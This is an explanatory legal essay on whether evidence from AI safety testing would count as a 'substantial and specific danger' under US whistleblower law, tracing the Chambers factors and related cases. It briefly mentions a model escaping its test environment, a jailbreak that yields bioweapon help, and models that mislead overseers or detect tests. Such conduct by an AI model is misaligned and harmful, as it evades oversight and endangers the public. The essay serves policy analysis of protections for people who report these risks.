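# Would evidence of dangerous AI capabilities count as a "substantial and specific danger" under whistleblower law?

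## What the danger standard is and why AI safety evidence raises a question

American whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. Many cover only reports of lawbreaking. Others also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no one has broken a law. Congress wrote that phrase for federal civil servants in 1978, and Illinois uses nearly the same words for employees in the state generally. Bills introduced in Congress since 2025 would extend the protection to people who work on artificial intelligence.

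Suppose an evaluator at an AI company is testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. The model normally refuses to help with weapons, but she finds that a jailbreak, an input that gets around those refusals, makes it give extremely effective help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. The company decides to release the model anyway. She takes her results to a government agency, and the company fires her. The outline of this case comes from the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers. The example assumes that no law forbids the release, and the analysis below depends on that assumption.

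Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so the evaluator would look first to section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It protects public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, whether to a government agency or internally. She has no violation to report, so the section does not help her. A newer California law, SB 53, protects some AI staff who report dangers, but on narrower terms. No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has legislated industry by industry, covering railway workers and food-processing workers, among others. Judges in many states let employees sue over a firing that violates a clear public policy, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether a given report will qualify.

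Trade-secret law has a similar gap. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has shielded people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection does not cover an evaluator who discloses test results containing trade secrets because they suspect danger but no violation.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts their complaint that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The article also describes a more recent incident, in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation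 broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

A danger standard fills the gap by basing protection on the hazard rather than on whether a rule was broken. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue for one in comments to a panel advising California on frontier AI. The panel's draft seemed to suggest protecting reports of lawful but risky conduct only where the company had violated its own policies. Bullock and Arnold objected that this rule would discourage companies from adopting strong safety policies, since each new commitment would give employees another possible violation to report. They noted that protection under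 existing danger laws depends on how serious and how likely the risk is.

This approach leaves workers uncertain about whether they are protected. A worker who suspects a crime can look up the statute, but one who suspects a danger has to guess whether a tribunal will later find it substantial and specific. She can avoid that guess if a safety rule covers the hazard. In *Wojcicki v. Department of the Air Force* (1996), the Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that decides federal employees' retaliation claims, held that a specific workplace-safety regulation covered the hazard an employee had reported. The report could therefore qualify as one about a violation, even if the danger was not substantial and specific. Because rules provide this alternative, the danger standard matters most in fields that have few of them.

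### From the 1978 Act to the Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress added the danger standard while the 1978 federal law was still a bill. The bill at first covered only violations of a law, rule or regulation, according to a 1983 research memo in the Alaska State Legislature's *Rep. Ward Introduces Bill to Protect State Employees* (1984). Congress then widened it to cover mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority and danger to the public. As enacted, the U.S. Congress' *Civil Service Reform Act of 1978* (1978) forbade officials to act against an employee "as a reprisal for" disclosing information that the employee reasonably believed to be evidence of any of these.

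*Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (Whitaker and Schmerling, 1998) quotes the Senate committee's report on the bill, which says protection is needed for a Pentagon employee who discloses billions of dollars in cost overruns and a nuclear engineer who questions the safety of certain plants. The committee also gave two examples to show the limits of the danger category. Judges still use them, and they appear in the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected, but an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency is not doing enough for the environment is not.

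In practice the 1978 law protected few people. The Merit Systems Protection Board found in 1984 that the law had contributed little, and that the share of employees who kept quiet about wrongdoing for fear of reprisal had almost doubled between 1980 and 1983. Much of the blame fell on the Office of Special Counsel, which the law had created to investigate reprisals and bring cases to the Board. The Board's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (2010) quotes a Senate report that said that, as of 1989, the office had not brought a corrective case on behalf of a whistleblower since 1979. A former Special Counsel had told the press that his advice to whistleblowers was "Don't put your head up, because it will get blown off."

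Congress passed a stronger bill in 1988. President Reagan refused to sign it, objecting that it made claims too easy to prove and that people "who are not genuine whistleblowers" could use it to delay deserved discipline. A compromise became law the next April as the *Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989*, or WPA. The WPA made the Special Counsel's office independent of the Board and let employees bring retaliation cases to the Board themselves. Until then, employees could raise retaliation only as a defence when appealing an action such as a dismissal.

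The wording on danger is the same as in 1978, but the words around it have changed. The 1978 text had "as a reprisal for" and "mismanagement", while the current text in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* has "because of" and "gross mismanagement".

### Who decides a claim, and in what order

A federal employee who claims retaliation usually has to go to the Office of Special Counsel first. If that office does not seek a remedy, or if 120 days pass without an answer, the employee can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Employees can appeal some punishments, including dismissal, directly to the Board. According to the Board's *Whistleblower Q&A*, an administrative judge decides the case, and either side can ask the three-member Board in Washington to review an unfavorable decision. The case may then go to the Federal Circuit or to any other federal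 appeals court with jurisdiction, according to the Board's *Judicial Review*. The Federal Circuit once heard nearly all of these appeals, and its rulings bind the Board, so its reading of "substantial and specific danger" matters most.

Most industry-specific federal statutes let private-sector workers complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration or sue in federal court, and state laws generally send them to state courts. An AI company employee who relied on a danger standard would therefore probably argue the case before an ordinary judge, even though a federal personnel board and one specialist appeals court have done the most to define "substantial and specific danger."

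Suppose the evaluator tests models for a federal agency, so the WPA covers her.

To show that she made a protected disclosure, the whistleblower has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that she disclosed information she reasonably believed to be evidence of a substantial and specific danger. Sincerity alone does not make her belief reasonable. Under the U.S. Code, a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts that she knew or could readily have found out must be able to reasonably conclude that the government's actions showed such a danger. She keeps her protection even if later work proves the AI model harmless, provided that her belief was reasonable on the facts she had.

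The next requirement is a punishment, which the statute calls a personnel action. Personnel actions include firing, a transfer, a poor performance evaluation, an order to undergo psychiatric testing, the enforcement of a nondisclosure agreement, and a threat of any of these, but not colleagues becoming unfriendly.

She must then show that her disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. This is a low bar, because the disclosure need not be the main reason. Under the U.S. Code, she can meet it with circumstantial evidence that the official knew of the disclosure and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to suspect a link.

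The burden then moves to the agency, which escapes liability if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing if she had not made the report. The Board's regulations describe this as proof that produces a "firm belief", a higher standard than the one she had to meet. An agency might meet this standard if it had begun dismissal proceedings months before her report, but it would struggle if it discovered her failings the week after.

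These burdens favour employees in principle, but Whitaker and Schmerling report that fewer than one in five of those who brought cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board between 1989 and 1993, the Act's early years, succeeded. Some claims never reach a hearing. The Board explained in its ruling on an appeal by Nikesha Williams that an employee bringing her own retaliation case must establish the Board's jurisdiction before she is entitled to a hearing, and that whether she made a protected disclosure is part of that question.

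AI safety evidence matters to the first step. If the evaluator's findings do not amount to a substantial and specific danger, her proof on the other steps is irrelevant, and the agency could admit that it fired her over the report without breaching this part of the Act. She would then need another ground. Federal employees have one in a separate provision that protects lawful disclosures to an Inspector General or the Special Counsel, whether or not they show a danger.

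Winning would not stop the release, either. The Board can put her back in her job and order back pay, damages and legal costs, but a retaliation case gives it no power over the model. The danger standard in such a case determines only whether the person who spoke up is protected, so a company could lose and keep selling the model. The 1989 Act deals with the danger itself through a separate process. When the Special Counsel finds a substantial likelihood that a report reveals such a danger, the head of the agency concerned must investigate and report back in writing.

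### The evidence an AI evaluator would bring

Four kinds of AI safety evidence are likely to appear in such a report.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network or help make a weapon. Many evaluations try to measure uplift, which is how much greater a person's chance of doing harm is with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

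Jailbreak tests check a model's safeguards, which are the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests and the filters that block them. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work.

Red-teaming is broader and less standardised. Testers look for harmful behaviour or weak safeguards before others find them, and their result may be a single alarming transcript instead of a percentage.

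A model shows signs of deceptive behaviour when it appears to mislead the people who use or oversee it, for instance by giving a false account of what it has done. A related sign is evaluation awareness, in which a model's output shows that it has detected a test. This casts doubt on whether the model will behave as well outside the test.

None of these closely resembles the Senate's reactor example, in which the engineer could point to one cooling system and say what would happen if it failed. The AI evaluator can name a particular model and a particular kind of help, so her claim is already much more specific than the environmental employee's general complaint. But she usually cannot name an attacker, a target or a date, and in the weapon case nobody is harmed unless a stranger chooses to jailbreak the model and then succeeds in building something. Since *Chambers*, tribunals have asked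 how likely the harm is, when it may occur and what its consequences would be. Sayidali and colleagues are encouraged that courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak. That reading helps an evaluator with the severity of the harm, but much less with explaining how likely the attack is and when it might come.

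## How the Chambers case turned the phrase into a test

Teresa Chambers became chief of the US Park Police in February 2002. The force polices monuments, parks and parkways in the Washington area and belongs to the National Park Service, part of the Department of the Interior. In 2003 the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for the force. Chambers objected, and on November 20 she told a *Washington Post* reporter that the force was pulling officers off patrol to guard the major monuments, and that parks and parkways were becoming less safe as a result. The article appeared on December 2, and the same day she emailed similar warnings to an aide on the House subcommittee that handles the Interior Department's funding.

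That evening her supervisor, Donald Murphy, ordered her not to give further interviews without approval. Three days later he put her on leave, and on December 17 he proposed to dismiss her on six charges of misconduct. Some concerned her remarks to the reporter and the aide, and others concerned disputes from earlier in the year for which nobody had disciplined her. The department dismissed her the following July.

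Chambers claimed retaliation. She lost before an administrative judge and then, in 2006, before a divided Board. She won in January 2011, after two appeals to the Federal Circuit and two more Board decisions.

### Why a policy dispute can still reveal a danger

In 2006 the Board treated Chambers's interview as an argument about money. In a passage the Federal Circuit later quoted, the Board wrote that she had disagreed with "considered judgments reached by policymakers after extensive study and discussion". It held that the law protects such a disagreement only if reasonable people could not debate whether the policy was legitimate.

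It took this rule from the Federal Circuit's *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004). John White, a civilian, ran off-duty education programmes at an Air Force base. In 1992 he told his superiors that new quality standards for the colleges teaching there were unsound and too burdensome, and that some colleges might leave. The Air Force moved him to another job. White argued that he had disclosed gross mismanagement, which the WPA lists separately from danger. The court ruled against him, holding that a lawful policy is gross mismanagement only if the error "is not debatable among reasonable people". White knew of complaints from 13 institutions, but at least 50 took part in the programme, and his own lawyer conceded that reasonable people could disagree about it.

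If the rule for gross mismanagement also applied to dangers, an agency could defeat most reports by showing that it had considered the danger beforehand. Chambers could hardly have proved that no reasonable official would hold a police budget steady. In 2008 the Federal Circuit held that the Board had used the wrong test, because Congress had given gross mismanagement and public danger separate standards. The judges understood why the Board had combined the two. Every police budget leaves some places less protected than others, so an employee could describe almost any spending decision as a risk to the public. But Chambers had also described the decision's effects on public safety, and the Board should have asked whether she reasonably believed that those effects were a substantial and specific danger. Judge Mayer, who dissented on other grounds, agreed on this point. In his view, it does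 not matter how carefully policymakers have studied a danger if it is real enough to qualify.

Congress later addressed policy disputes in the *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012*, which changed the definition of "disclosure" to exclude communications about policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority. The exclusion does not apply if the employee reasonably believes that the information shows one of the listed wrongs, including a substantial and specific danger. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2012), in its report on the Act, traced the clause to a 2003 hearing where an association of senior federal executives worried that the law might protect employees who simply disagreed with their managers' lawful decisions. The committee wanted to exclude "general philosophical or policy disagreements" without excluding evidence of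 danger that resulted from a policy.

The clause changes very little for danger reports. The exclusion does not apply to an employee who reasonably believes she is revealing a substantial and specific danger, and an employee without that belief was never protected under the danger standard. An agency therefore gains nothing by calling its decision a policy choice, because it still has to argue about the danger.

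### The three factors

After rejecting the Board's test, the court developed its own, starting from the Senate committee's 1978 examples of the reactor engineer and the environmental employee. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs quotes the sentence just before those examples, which limits protection to dangers "which are both substantial and specific". The environment is important, but the environmental employee's complaint fails because it doesn't identify a particular hazard. The engineer names a piece of equipment and says what is wrong with it. His example also shows that a danger can qualify before anyone gets hurt, since an inadequate cooling system may run for years without an accident.

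The court then cited two earlier rulings that leaned against employees. In *Sazinski* the Board had refused protection for remote or ill-defined perils, and in *Herman* the Federal Circuit had refused it for a danger that might only arise in the future. Instead of leaving the matter there, the Federal Circuit set out factors to guide the decision, now known as the Chambers factors:

- **Likelihood.** If harm could result only "under speculative or improbable conditions", the disclosure should not have protection.
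- **Timing.** Harm that is likely in the immediate or near future counts much more strongly towards protection than harm likely only in the distant future.
- **Consequences.** The court called this "the nature of the harm" and gave no minimum number of deaths or injuries.

The court used likelihood and timing to judge whether a danger is specific, and consequences to judge whether the danger is substantial. This departs from ordinary English, in which a specific warning is a detailed one. An employee could describe a possible accident in full detail and still fail to show a specific danger if the accident would require several unlikely events.

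The statute requires a danger to be both substantial and specific, and the severity of the outcome bears only on whether it is substantial. This matters for anyone who warns of a small chance of an enormous disaster. A risk analyst would multiply the probability by the damage and might find the result alarming, but the court did not describe any such calculation. However, the court referred to a variety of factors and set no cut-off for any of them. The 2008 opinion therefore neither forbids nor requires a tribunal to accept a lower probability when the stakes are very high.

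The factors apply to any public danger. In *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017), for instance, the Federal Circuit heard the case of an employee who had pressed for a new satellite sensor to detect nuclear explosions.

Judge Mayer would have ended Chambers's case in 2008. He contrasted her with the employee in *Braga*, who had reported that body armour would not withstand real mines. He wrote that Chambers feared "unnamed, unidentified, hypothetical criminal actors", which made her warning too unspecific to protect. An employer could make the same argument against an evaluator who fears that a stranger will one day misuse a model. The majority did not answer this argument and sent the case back so that the Board could apply the factors itself.

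### Which of her statements qualified

By then the Board had two members. Chairman Neil McPhie thought the law protected several of Chambers's statements but that the department would have dismissed her anyway. Vice Chairman Mary Rose thought the law protected none of them. They agreed only that her dismissal should stand, and Chambers appealed again.

In 2010 the Federal Circuit held that a statement Chambers made in the newspaper article was protected. She had said that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. More accidents are a serious danger to the public, and she had identified both a particular result and its cause, the reduced patrols. As for likelihood, the harm was certain because it had already happened.

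The court found that employees in earlier cases had succeeded when they offered specific evidence of past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm". The second option matters to people who test products before release because they seldom have past harm to point to.

Chambers was less successful in defending her disclosure of a budget figure. The article reported that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, and the department had charged her with revealing confidential budget talks. She accepted that revealing the figure did not by itself disclose a danger, but argued that it was part of a larger warning that too little money meant too few officers, which was dangerous. The court disagreed and upheld the charge. This is a reason for someone reporting on an AI model to be careful about what else they include. If an evaluator's memo about dangerous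 test results also gives the launch date and expected revenue, the law may protect disclosure of the results but not of the commercial details.

The court did not rule on her other remarks because the department had put three of her statements to the *Post* into a single charge with a single supporting allegation, and one protected statement was enough to defeat the whole charge. The court sent the case back for the Board to decide whether the remaining charges justified dismissal.

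In January 2011 the Board, which had two new members, reviewed the remarks that the court had left open. The table shows how the two decisions treated Chambers's main statements.

| What Chambers said | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents had risen on a parkway with two officers instead of four | Yes (court, 2010) | The harm had happened and she named its cause |
| Drug dealers were taking over smaller parks after officers moved to the monuments | Yes (Board, 2011) | The harm was already happening |
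| Officers had to let drunk drivers go, because an arrest would take two officers off the street | Yes (Board, 2011) | She named the cause of a present danger to other road users |
| There were no longer enough officers to protect the city's green spaces | Yes (Board, 2011) | It summed up her more detailed remarks |
| Officers were working 12-hour shifts with few bathroom breaks | No (Board, 2011) | She gave no example of fatigue endangering anyone |
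| She feared that a visitor or employee would come to harm or die | No (Board, 2011) | It was vague, and her other remarks did not support it |
| The staffing crisis would almost surely cost lives or destroy a monument | No (Board, 2011) | It was too speculative |
| She had asked for $8 million more | No (court, 2010) | The figure revealed no danger |

Chambers's gravest predictions failed the test because she gave no way to judge them. Two years after the attacks of September 11, she warned of the loss of a national monument, which would be far worse than drug dealing in a small park. The Board accepted that there might be a staffing level below which it would be reasonable to forecast deaths, but found nothing in her words to show that she believed the force had reached it. By that reasoning, a forecast can qualify if it comes with a threshold and evidence that the threshold has been crossed.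 An AI evaluator who writes only that a model "could kill millions" has the same problem as Chambers. She would have a stronger case if she stated what a person needs to know to make a given weapon and showed that the model supplied it.

The Board protected some general remarks. The statement about green spaces is as vague as the one about harm or death, but it summarized detailed claims about patrols and drug dealing, and the Board protected it along with them. The drug-dealing claim did not support the forecast that visitors would die, so that forecast had no detailed claim behind it.

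The department then had to prove that it would have dismissed Chambers anyway, and it could not. Murphy had taken no action over the older disputes until the article appeared, and the official who made the final decision had testified that he relied partly on a charge the court had since struck down. The Board ordered the department to reinstate her with back pay and interest, six and a half years after her dismissal.

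Rose, the only member to have sat on both panels, agreed with the outcome but thought the case was an anomaly. Agency heads are normally expected to support the administration's policies, and the WPA does not cover posts designated in advance as policy-making, but nobody had ever designated the post of Park Police chief. A federal official who sets policy on releasing AI models might well hold a designated post, and then the Act would not protect her, however good her evidence was.

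### What it takes for a belief to be reasonable

Whether a belief is reasonable depends on the view of a disinterested observer, a test that comes from an earlier stage of John White's dispute with the Air Force. The Board had ruled for White because he knew the education programme well and colleagues in similar jobs shared his opinion of it. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision in *Lachance v. White* (1999). It held that an employee's subjective view is not enough, even if other employees share it, and that the Board has to examine the evidence for itself. It added that the WPA is not "a weapon in arguments over policy". Congress wrote the observer test into the statute in 2012, and the test now covers dangers as well as mismanagement.

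A warning therefore does not become reasonable just because many people share it. If 50 researchers sign a letter saying that a model is dangerous, their agreement has some relevance, but a tribunal would still want to see what they based their claim on.

In *Lachance*, the court also said that any review would begin by presuming that officials had acted properly, and that the presumption stands unless there is "irrefragable proof to the contrary", meaning proof that is impossible to refute. This alarmed whistleblowers' advocates. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs observed that, read literally, it would have required indisputable proof of wrongdoing before the law protected anyone. The Federal Circuit abandoned that standard in White's 2004 appeal, and the U.S. Code now allows an employee to rebut the presumption with "substantial evidence", which can be less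 than is needed to show that something is more likely than not.

An evaluator therefore has to show that a reasonable person could conclude from her results that the danger was substantial and specific, and the Chambers factors apply to that question. She does not have to prove the danger or show that an attack using the model would probably have taken place.

Evidence that emerges after a disclosure is mostly irrelevant. In White's 2004 appeal, both sides relied on reports written after he had spoken up, and the Federal Circuit called them irrelevant except where they reflected information already available to him. This rule protects an evaluator whose model later proves harmless, but it would also stop her from using an accident a year later to justify a warning that was baseless when she gave it.

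Although accidents can rise for many reasons, the Federal Circuit found it reasonable for Chambers to blame the missing patrols, partly because she had expertise in public safety and knew the areas she policed. Murphy had also acknowledged that changes in patrols could affect traffic safety. The Board applied the same reasoning to drug dealing.

Chambers's experience made her claims about cause and effect more believable, but it could not make up for missing facts, and she lost on her claims about the monument and the long shifts. Expertise can even count against an employee. In *Lachance*, the Federal Circuit cited an earlier case in which an examiner's experience, together with clear rules, meant he could not claim a reasonable belief, presumably because he should have known better. A biologist who reports that a chatbot explained how to grow a dangerous pathogen will be more credible than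 a software engineer who reports the same. But a tribunal may also expect the biologist to have noticed if the answer was wrong or could be found in any textbook.

### When experts disagree about releasing a model

Suppose the evaluator with the bioweapon results works for a federal agency that has built the model and plans to release it. The agency asks a panel of specialists to review her results. Some want to delay the release, but others think anyone who followed the model's advice would still fail in the laboratory. The agency head approves the release, the evaluator warns a congressional committee, and the agency fires her.

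If she calls the release gross mismanagement, the split will probably defeat her claim, because it is good evidence that reasonable people could debate the decision. The split does not settle a claim about danger, because that claim depends on whether a disinterested observer *could* reasonably conclude that the danger existed, and reasonable observers can draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

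The specialists' objections still matter if they rest on facts. Suppose another team found that novices using the model did no better in the laboratory than novices using a search engine. If the evaluator had read that study, or could easily have opened it, the imaginary observer knows its findings too. The evaluator would then need some reason to think the danger remained, perhaps that the novices had used the model with its safeguards switched on. If the agency had kept the study in files she could not see, it should not count against her. The Federal Circuit took that approach to gross mismanagement in 2004, and the statutory test for dangers uses the same words about what an employee knew and could readily ascertain.

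Experts can also agree about what a model does but disagree about whether to release it. Some of the panel might accept that the model would help a weapon-maker but believe that its value to medical research outweighs the risk. This closely resembles the budget dispute in Chambers's case. The evaluator's view that the agency struck the wrong balance is a policy opinion and is not protected by itself. Her account of what the model produced, and what someone could do with it, is evidence of a danger, and the agency cannot remove its protection by showing that it weighed the risk carefully. If a memo contains both, a tribunal may well go through it sentence by sentence, as the Board did with Chambers's interview.

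The one large difference between the evaluator and Chambers is that an unreleased model has not yet hurt anyone, while the court and the Board protected Chambers's accounts of things already happening on the roads and in the parks, together with general remarks that summed them up. A better comparison is *Johnston v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2008), which the Federal Circuit cited in 2010 as an example of a sufficient warning. Johnston worked for an agency that transports nuclear weapons. She objected to a proposal to hand safety management to people without the right education and experience, and she detailed the risks in the agency's training. The change was only a proposal and plainly a question of policy, but her allegations were enough for the Board to hear the case. Getting a hearing required detailed allegations, which is an easier standard than the evaluator would eventually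 face, because to win she would have to prove that her belief was reasonable.

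## How likely and how soon the harm must be

Someone who reports a danger found while testing a model before release is warning about future harm, and employees who give such warnings have had mixed results. Julie Johnston, whose agency moves nuclear weapons, got a hearing over a change that her managers had only proposed. Other employees warned of suicide or nuclear attack and did not get a hearing. The results depended largely on how many other things had to go wrong before anyone would be hurt, and on what the employee could say about how likely each was.

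### Warnings that depend on something else going wrong

Richard Herman was the chief psychologist at a federal prison camp on Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The camp had no room for watching suicidal inmates and relied on an informal agreement to use one at the base hospital. In July 1997 Herman urged the associate warden to put the agreement in writing or create a room at the camp. Two months later the prison service moved him to a staff post at another site, and he claimed the move was retaliation.

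Herman lost in the Federal Circuit's *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999). A suitable suicide-watch room existed, and he feared only that it might be unavailable if someone "dropped the ball". The prison camp had gone at least three years without putting an inmate on suicide watch, and he had not shown a "specific and substantial likelihood" that anyone would need the room.

The death Herman feared could happen only if an inmate became suicidal and the agreement failed at that moment, and he gave the court no reason to expect either. In 2008 the Federal Circuit cited his case for the rule that the law does not protect disclosure of a danger "only potentially arising in the future". The 1999 opinion is narrower than that wording, which, read literally, would exclude every warning about harm that has not happened yet. The opinion left open protection for an employee who could show that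 the need was likely to arise. When the Federal Circuit quoted the rule again in 2017, it added that the rule applies if the danger is not "substantial and specific".

The camp's three years without needing the room are weak evidence about how likely a rare event is. If the chance of needing it were one in five each year, the camp would still go three years without needing it about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The court had other reasons for its decision, but a period without incidents can easily make a danger look more remote than it is.

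The 2017 case, *Standley*, involved a longer chain of events. Vaughn Standley was an engineer at the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration, where he worked on satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions. In 2014 he pressed for a third version of a sensor that watches for explosions in space. His supervisor considered cutting its funding because he did not want the agency to be "stuck paying" for it for the next 20 years. Standley was later passed over for a director's job and claimed retaliation. He argued that the country might lose its ability to detect nuclear explosions and that this endangered the public.

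The Board accepted that weaker detection could affect public safety. But Standley had not alleged any quantifiable harm or likelihood of harm, so he had not shown "more than a possibility occurring at an undefined point in the future". The Federal Circuit saw no error in this. Standley gave no likelihood that somebody would set off a nuclear weapon in space, that the remaining sensors would miss it, or that the failure to detect it would hurt people, all of which would have to happen for his warning to come true.

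*Standley* is not strong authority. Standley represented himself and did not challenge the Board's findings about likelihood. The court marked its decision as nonprecedential, so later panels need not follow it. The judges also ruled against him on the separate ground that funding the sensor was a policy choice for an interagency committee and that senior people elsewhere in government opposed it too.

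### Why Johnston's warning did better

Johnston's agency trains armed staff to defend nuclear weapons. The exercises often use live fire and explosives, sometimes in fog, sleet or extreme heat. She warned that people could be seriously injured if staff with too little safety experience reviewed the training plans. She cited accidents in November 2002, January 2003 and November 2004, which she blamed on flaws in the agency's risk assessments.

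The government replied that the new reviewers would receive training and have a team leader. In *Johnston v. Merit System Protection Board* (Mayer, 2008), the Federal Circuit answered that this argument concerned whether Johnston could prove her claim and was no reason to deny her a hearing.

Like Johnston, Standley needed only to make a non-frivolous allegation, so the burden of proof does not explain why he failed and she succeeded. Johnston could point to a dangerous activity that went on routinely and had already injured people, while Standley had no comparable history to cite. She could also point to a change that would make injuries more likely. She could not say when the next accident would happen, but the court did not require her to.

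Johnston gave no probability either. The Board faulted Standley for not alleging a *quantifiable* harm or likelihood. An employee apparently does not need to give a figure, but she does need to supply enough facts to support a rough estimate.

Judge Mayer also wrote the *Chambers* dissent, in which he dismissed fears about hypothetical criminals. The two opinions are consistent because the danger Johnston warned about did not depend on criminals. Her colleagues were taking part in a simulated attack, and an ordinary training accident would have been enough to cause harm.

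### How much harm the reported problem adds

A warning can fail on likelihood even when the harm is certain. Ruth Etzel, a pediatrician, ran the children's health office at the Environmental Protection Agency. In October 2018, after the agency had put her on leave, she told CBS that a national strategy to remove lead from children's surroundings had stalled and that children would "continue to be poisoned". Nobody disputed that lead was harming children. The agency later rated her performance unsatisfactory, cut her pay by 10% and moved her out of the senior executive ranks.

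The Federal Circuit nevertheless ruled against Etzel in *Etzel v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). In assessing likelihood, Judge Stark, writing for the court, looked for harm caused by the agency's inaction, separate from the harm lead was already causing. Etzel had not named any measure the strategy should have included, so nobody could say what difference the delay would make. On timing, she argued that the harm was "ongoing now", but Stark replied that a continuing danger does not by itself show that the inaction will have any consequence.

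He pointed out that in the cases employees won, the danger had increased. Accidents had risen on Chambers's parkway, and Johnston's proposed reviewers would have made injuries more likely. In *Hessami* (2020), an employee reported that a named government doctor was keeping hepatitis C patients on a drug regimen longer than recommended, which exposed them to more side effects. By contrast, an employee called Auston lost in 2010 because he complained of understaffing without alleging that it left equipment unhygienic.

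*Etzel* is nonprecedential too, but its approach makes sense for any danger that already exists in some form. Some people already want to build weapons and can get help from other sources. An AI evaluator would therefore need to show how much the model adds to that danger, which uplift studies try to measure.

The Ninth Circuit (2024) rejected a claim that was vague in a different way. An employee named Valenzuela had reported an alarm that reset itself. The judges assumed he was right about the fault, but he had not described any specific harm it could cause, so they classed the danger as a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril". An alarm that resets itself could let people die or could be a minor nuisance, and judges will not necessarily work out which. Anyone who reports a broken safeguard should explain what it protects against and what could happen without it.

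### Dangers that depend on an attacker

Carlos Aquino, a passenger screener at the airport in San Juan, Puerto Rico, complained in June 2011 that his supervisor had removed the posts that guided the queue. He said that without them a passenger might walk around the checkpoint or choose a line that avoided the body scanner, which can find explosives that a metal detector misses. Six days later the supervisor reported him for not paying attention to his work, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) fired him.

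In *Aquino v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), the Merit Systems Protection Board rejected the TSA's argument that Aquino's warning about a security gap was too speculative, and upheld an order to give him his job back. Nobody had smuggled a bomb through the gap, and Aquino could not name anyone who planned to. But the Board held that threats of violence against aircraft are "neither speculative nor improbable", and that he did not have to prove anyone was being harmed when he spoke. It cited an earlier case in which an employee had reported that staff were failing to change a patient's dressings. The law protected that report whether or not the patient suffered, because the potential harm was easy to foresee.

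The Board treated the government's own precautions as evidence that an attack was likely, reasoning that the TSA would not use body scanners and pick passengers at random for them unless the threat was serious and imminent. It drew this reasoning from *Miller* (2009), which involved a TSA employee whose job resembled red-teaming. According to Courthouse News, Stanley Miller oversaw covert tests in which his team tried to get simulated bombs past airport screeners. The agency threatened to suspend him for 14 days after he said that changes to screening procedures endangered the public. Gilbert Employment Law's *Whistleblower Protection for Screener* reports that the Board held that such concerns were protected.

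Neither Aquino nor the Board estimated the chance of an attack in San Juan. The chance that a terrorist would exploit that gap before someone put the posts back was surely tiny. The Board considered attacks on aviation in general, which have happened often enough that the threat is clearly real. Disputes over likelihood often depend on how broadly the attack is defined. An agency can make almost any attack look improbable by defining it as a bomber at one checkpoint in one month, while an employee can make it look likely by using a broader category.

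The argument from precautions might have helped Standley too. In 2008 Congress required the Pentagon to maintain its ability to detect nuclear explosions from space, which suggests that officials took the threat seriously. But Aquino reported that someone had removed a barrier already in use, whereas Standley wanted a new sensor that was only one possible way to maintain the country's defences.

A precaution does not prove that an event is likely, because governments sometimes guard against unlikely events that would be terrible. Likewise, an AI company's filters against weapons questions show that the company considered misuse worth preventing, but it may have thought the chance was small.

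*Aquino* is a precedent for the Board's own judges, but the Federal Circuit does not have to follow it.

### A rare disaster compared with a few accidents

In one hypothetical case, a safety engineer at a chemical plant calculates that a faulty valve creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a gas leak that would kill 10,000 people, or 10 expected deaths a year. In another, a police officer reports that missing patrols led to five deaths on a road last year and that the patrols are still missing.

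| | Faulty valve | Missing patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths so far | 0 | 5 |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of no deaths in the next ten years | About 99% | Close to zero |

Although the valve is twice as deadly on average, the officer has the stronger claim under the Chambers factors, because people have already died and the officer can name the cause. The chance of a leak is only about 4% even over 40 years, so the engineer's warning will probably look mistaken throughout her career.

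The timing factor makes her position worse. She knows only that the chance of a leak is 1 in 1,000 each year, so it could happen tomorrow or not for thousands of years. A tribunal that counts this low probability against her on likelihood may count the same fact against her again on timing.

She could describe the same risk just as accurately in ways that sound more alarming. If 1,000 plants use the valve and each has the same independent risk, the chance of at least one leak in the next year is about 63%. If the yearly risk with a sound valve would be only 1 in 100,000, the fault has made a disaster 100 times more likely. This comparison would also answer the objection in *Etzel*, because it isolates the harm that the fault adds.

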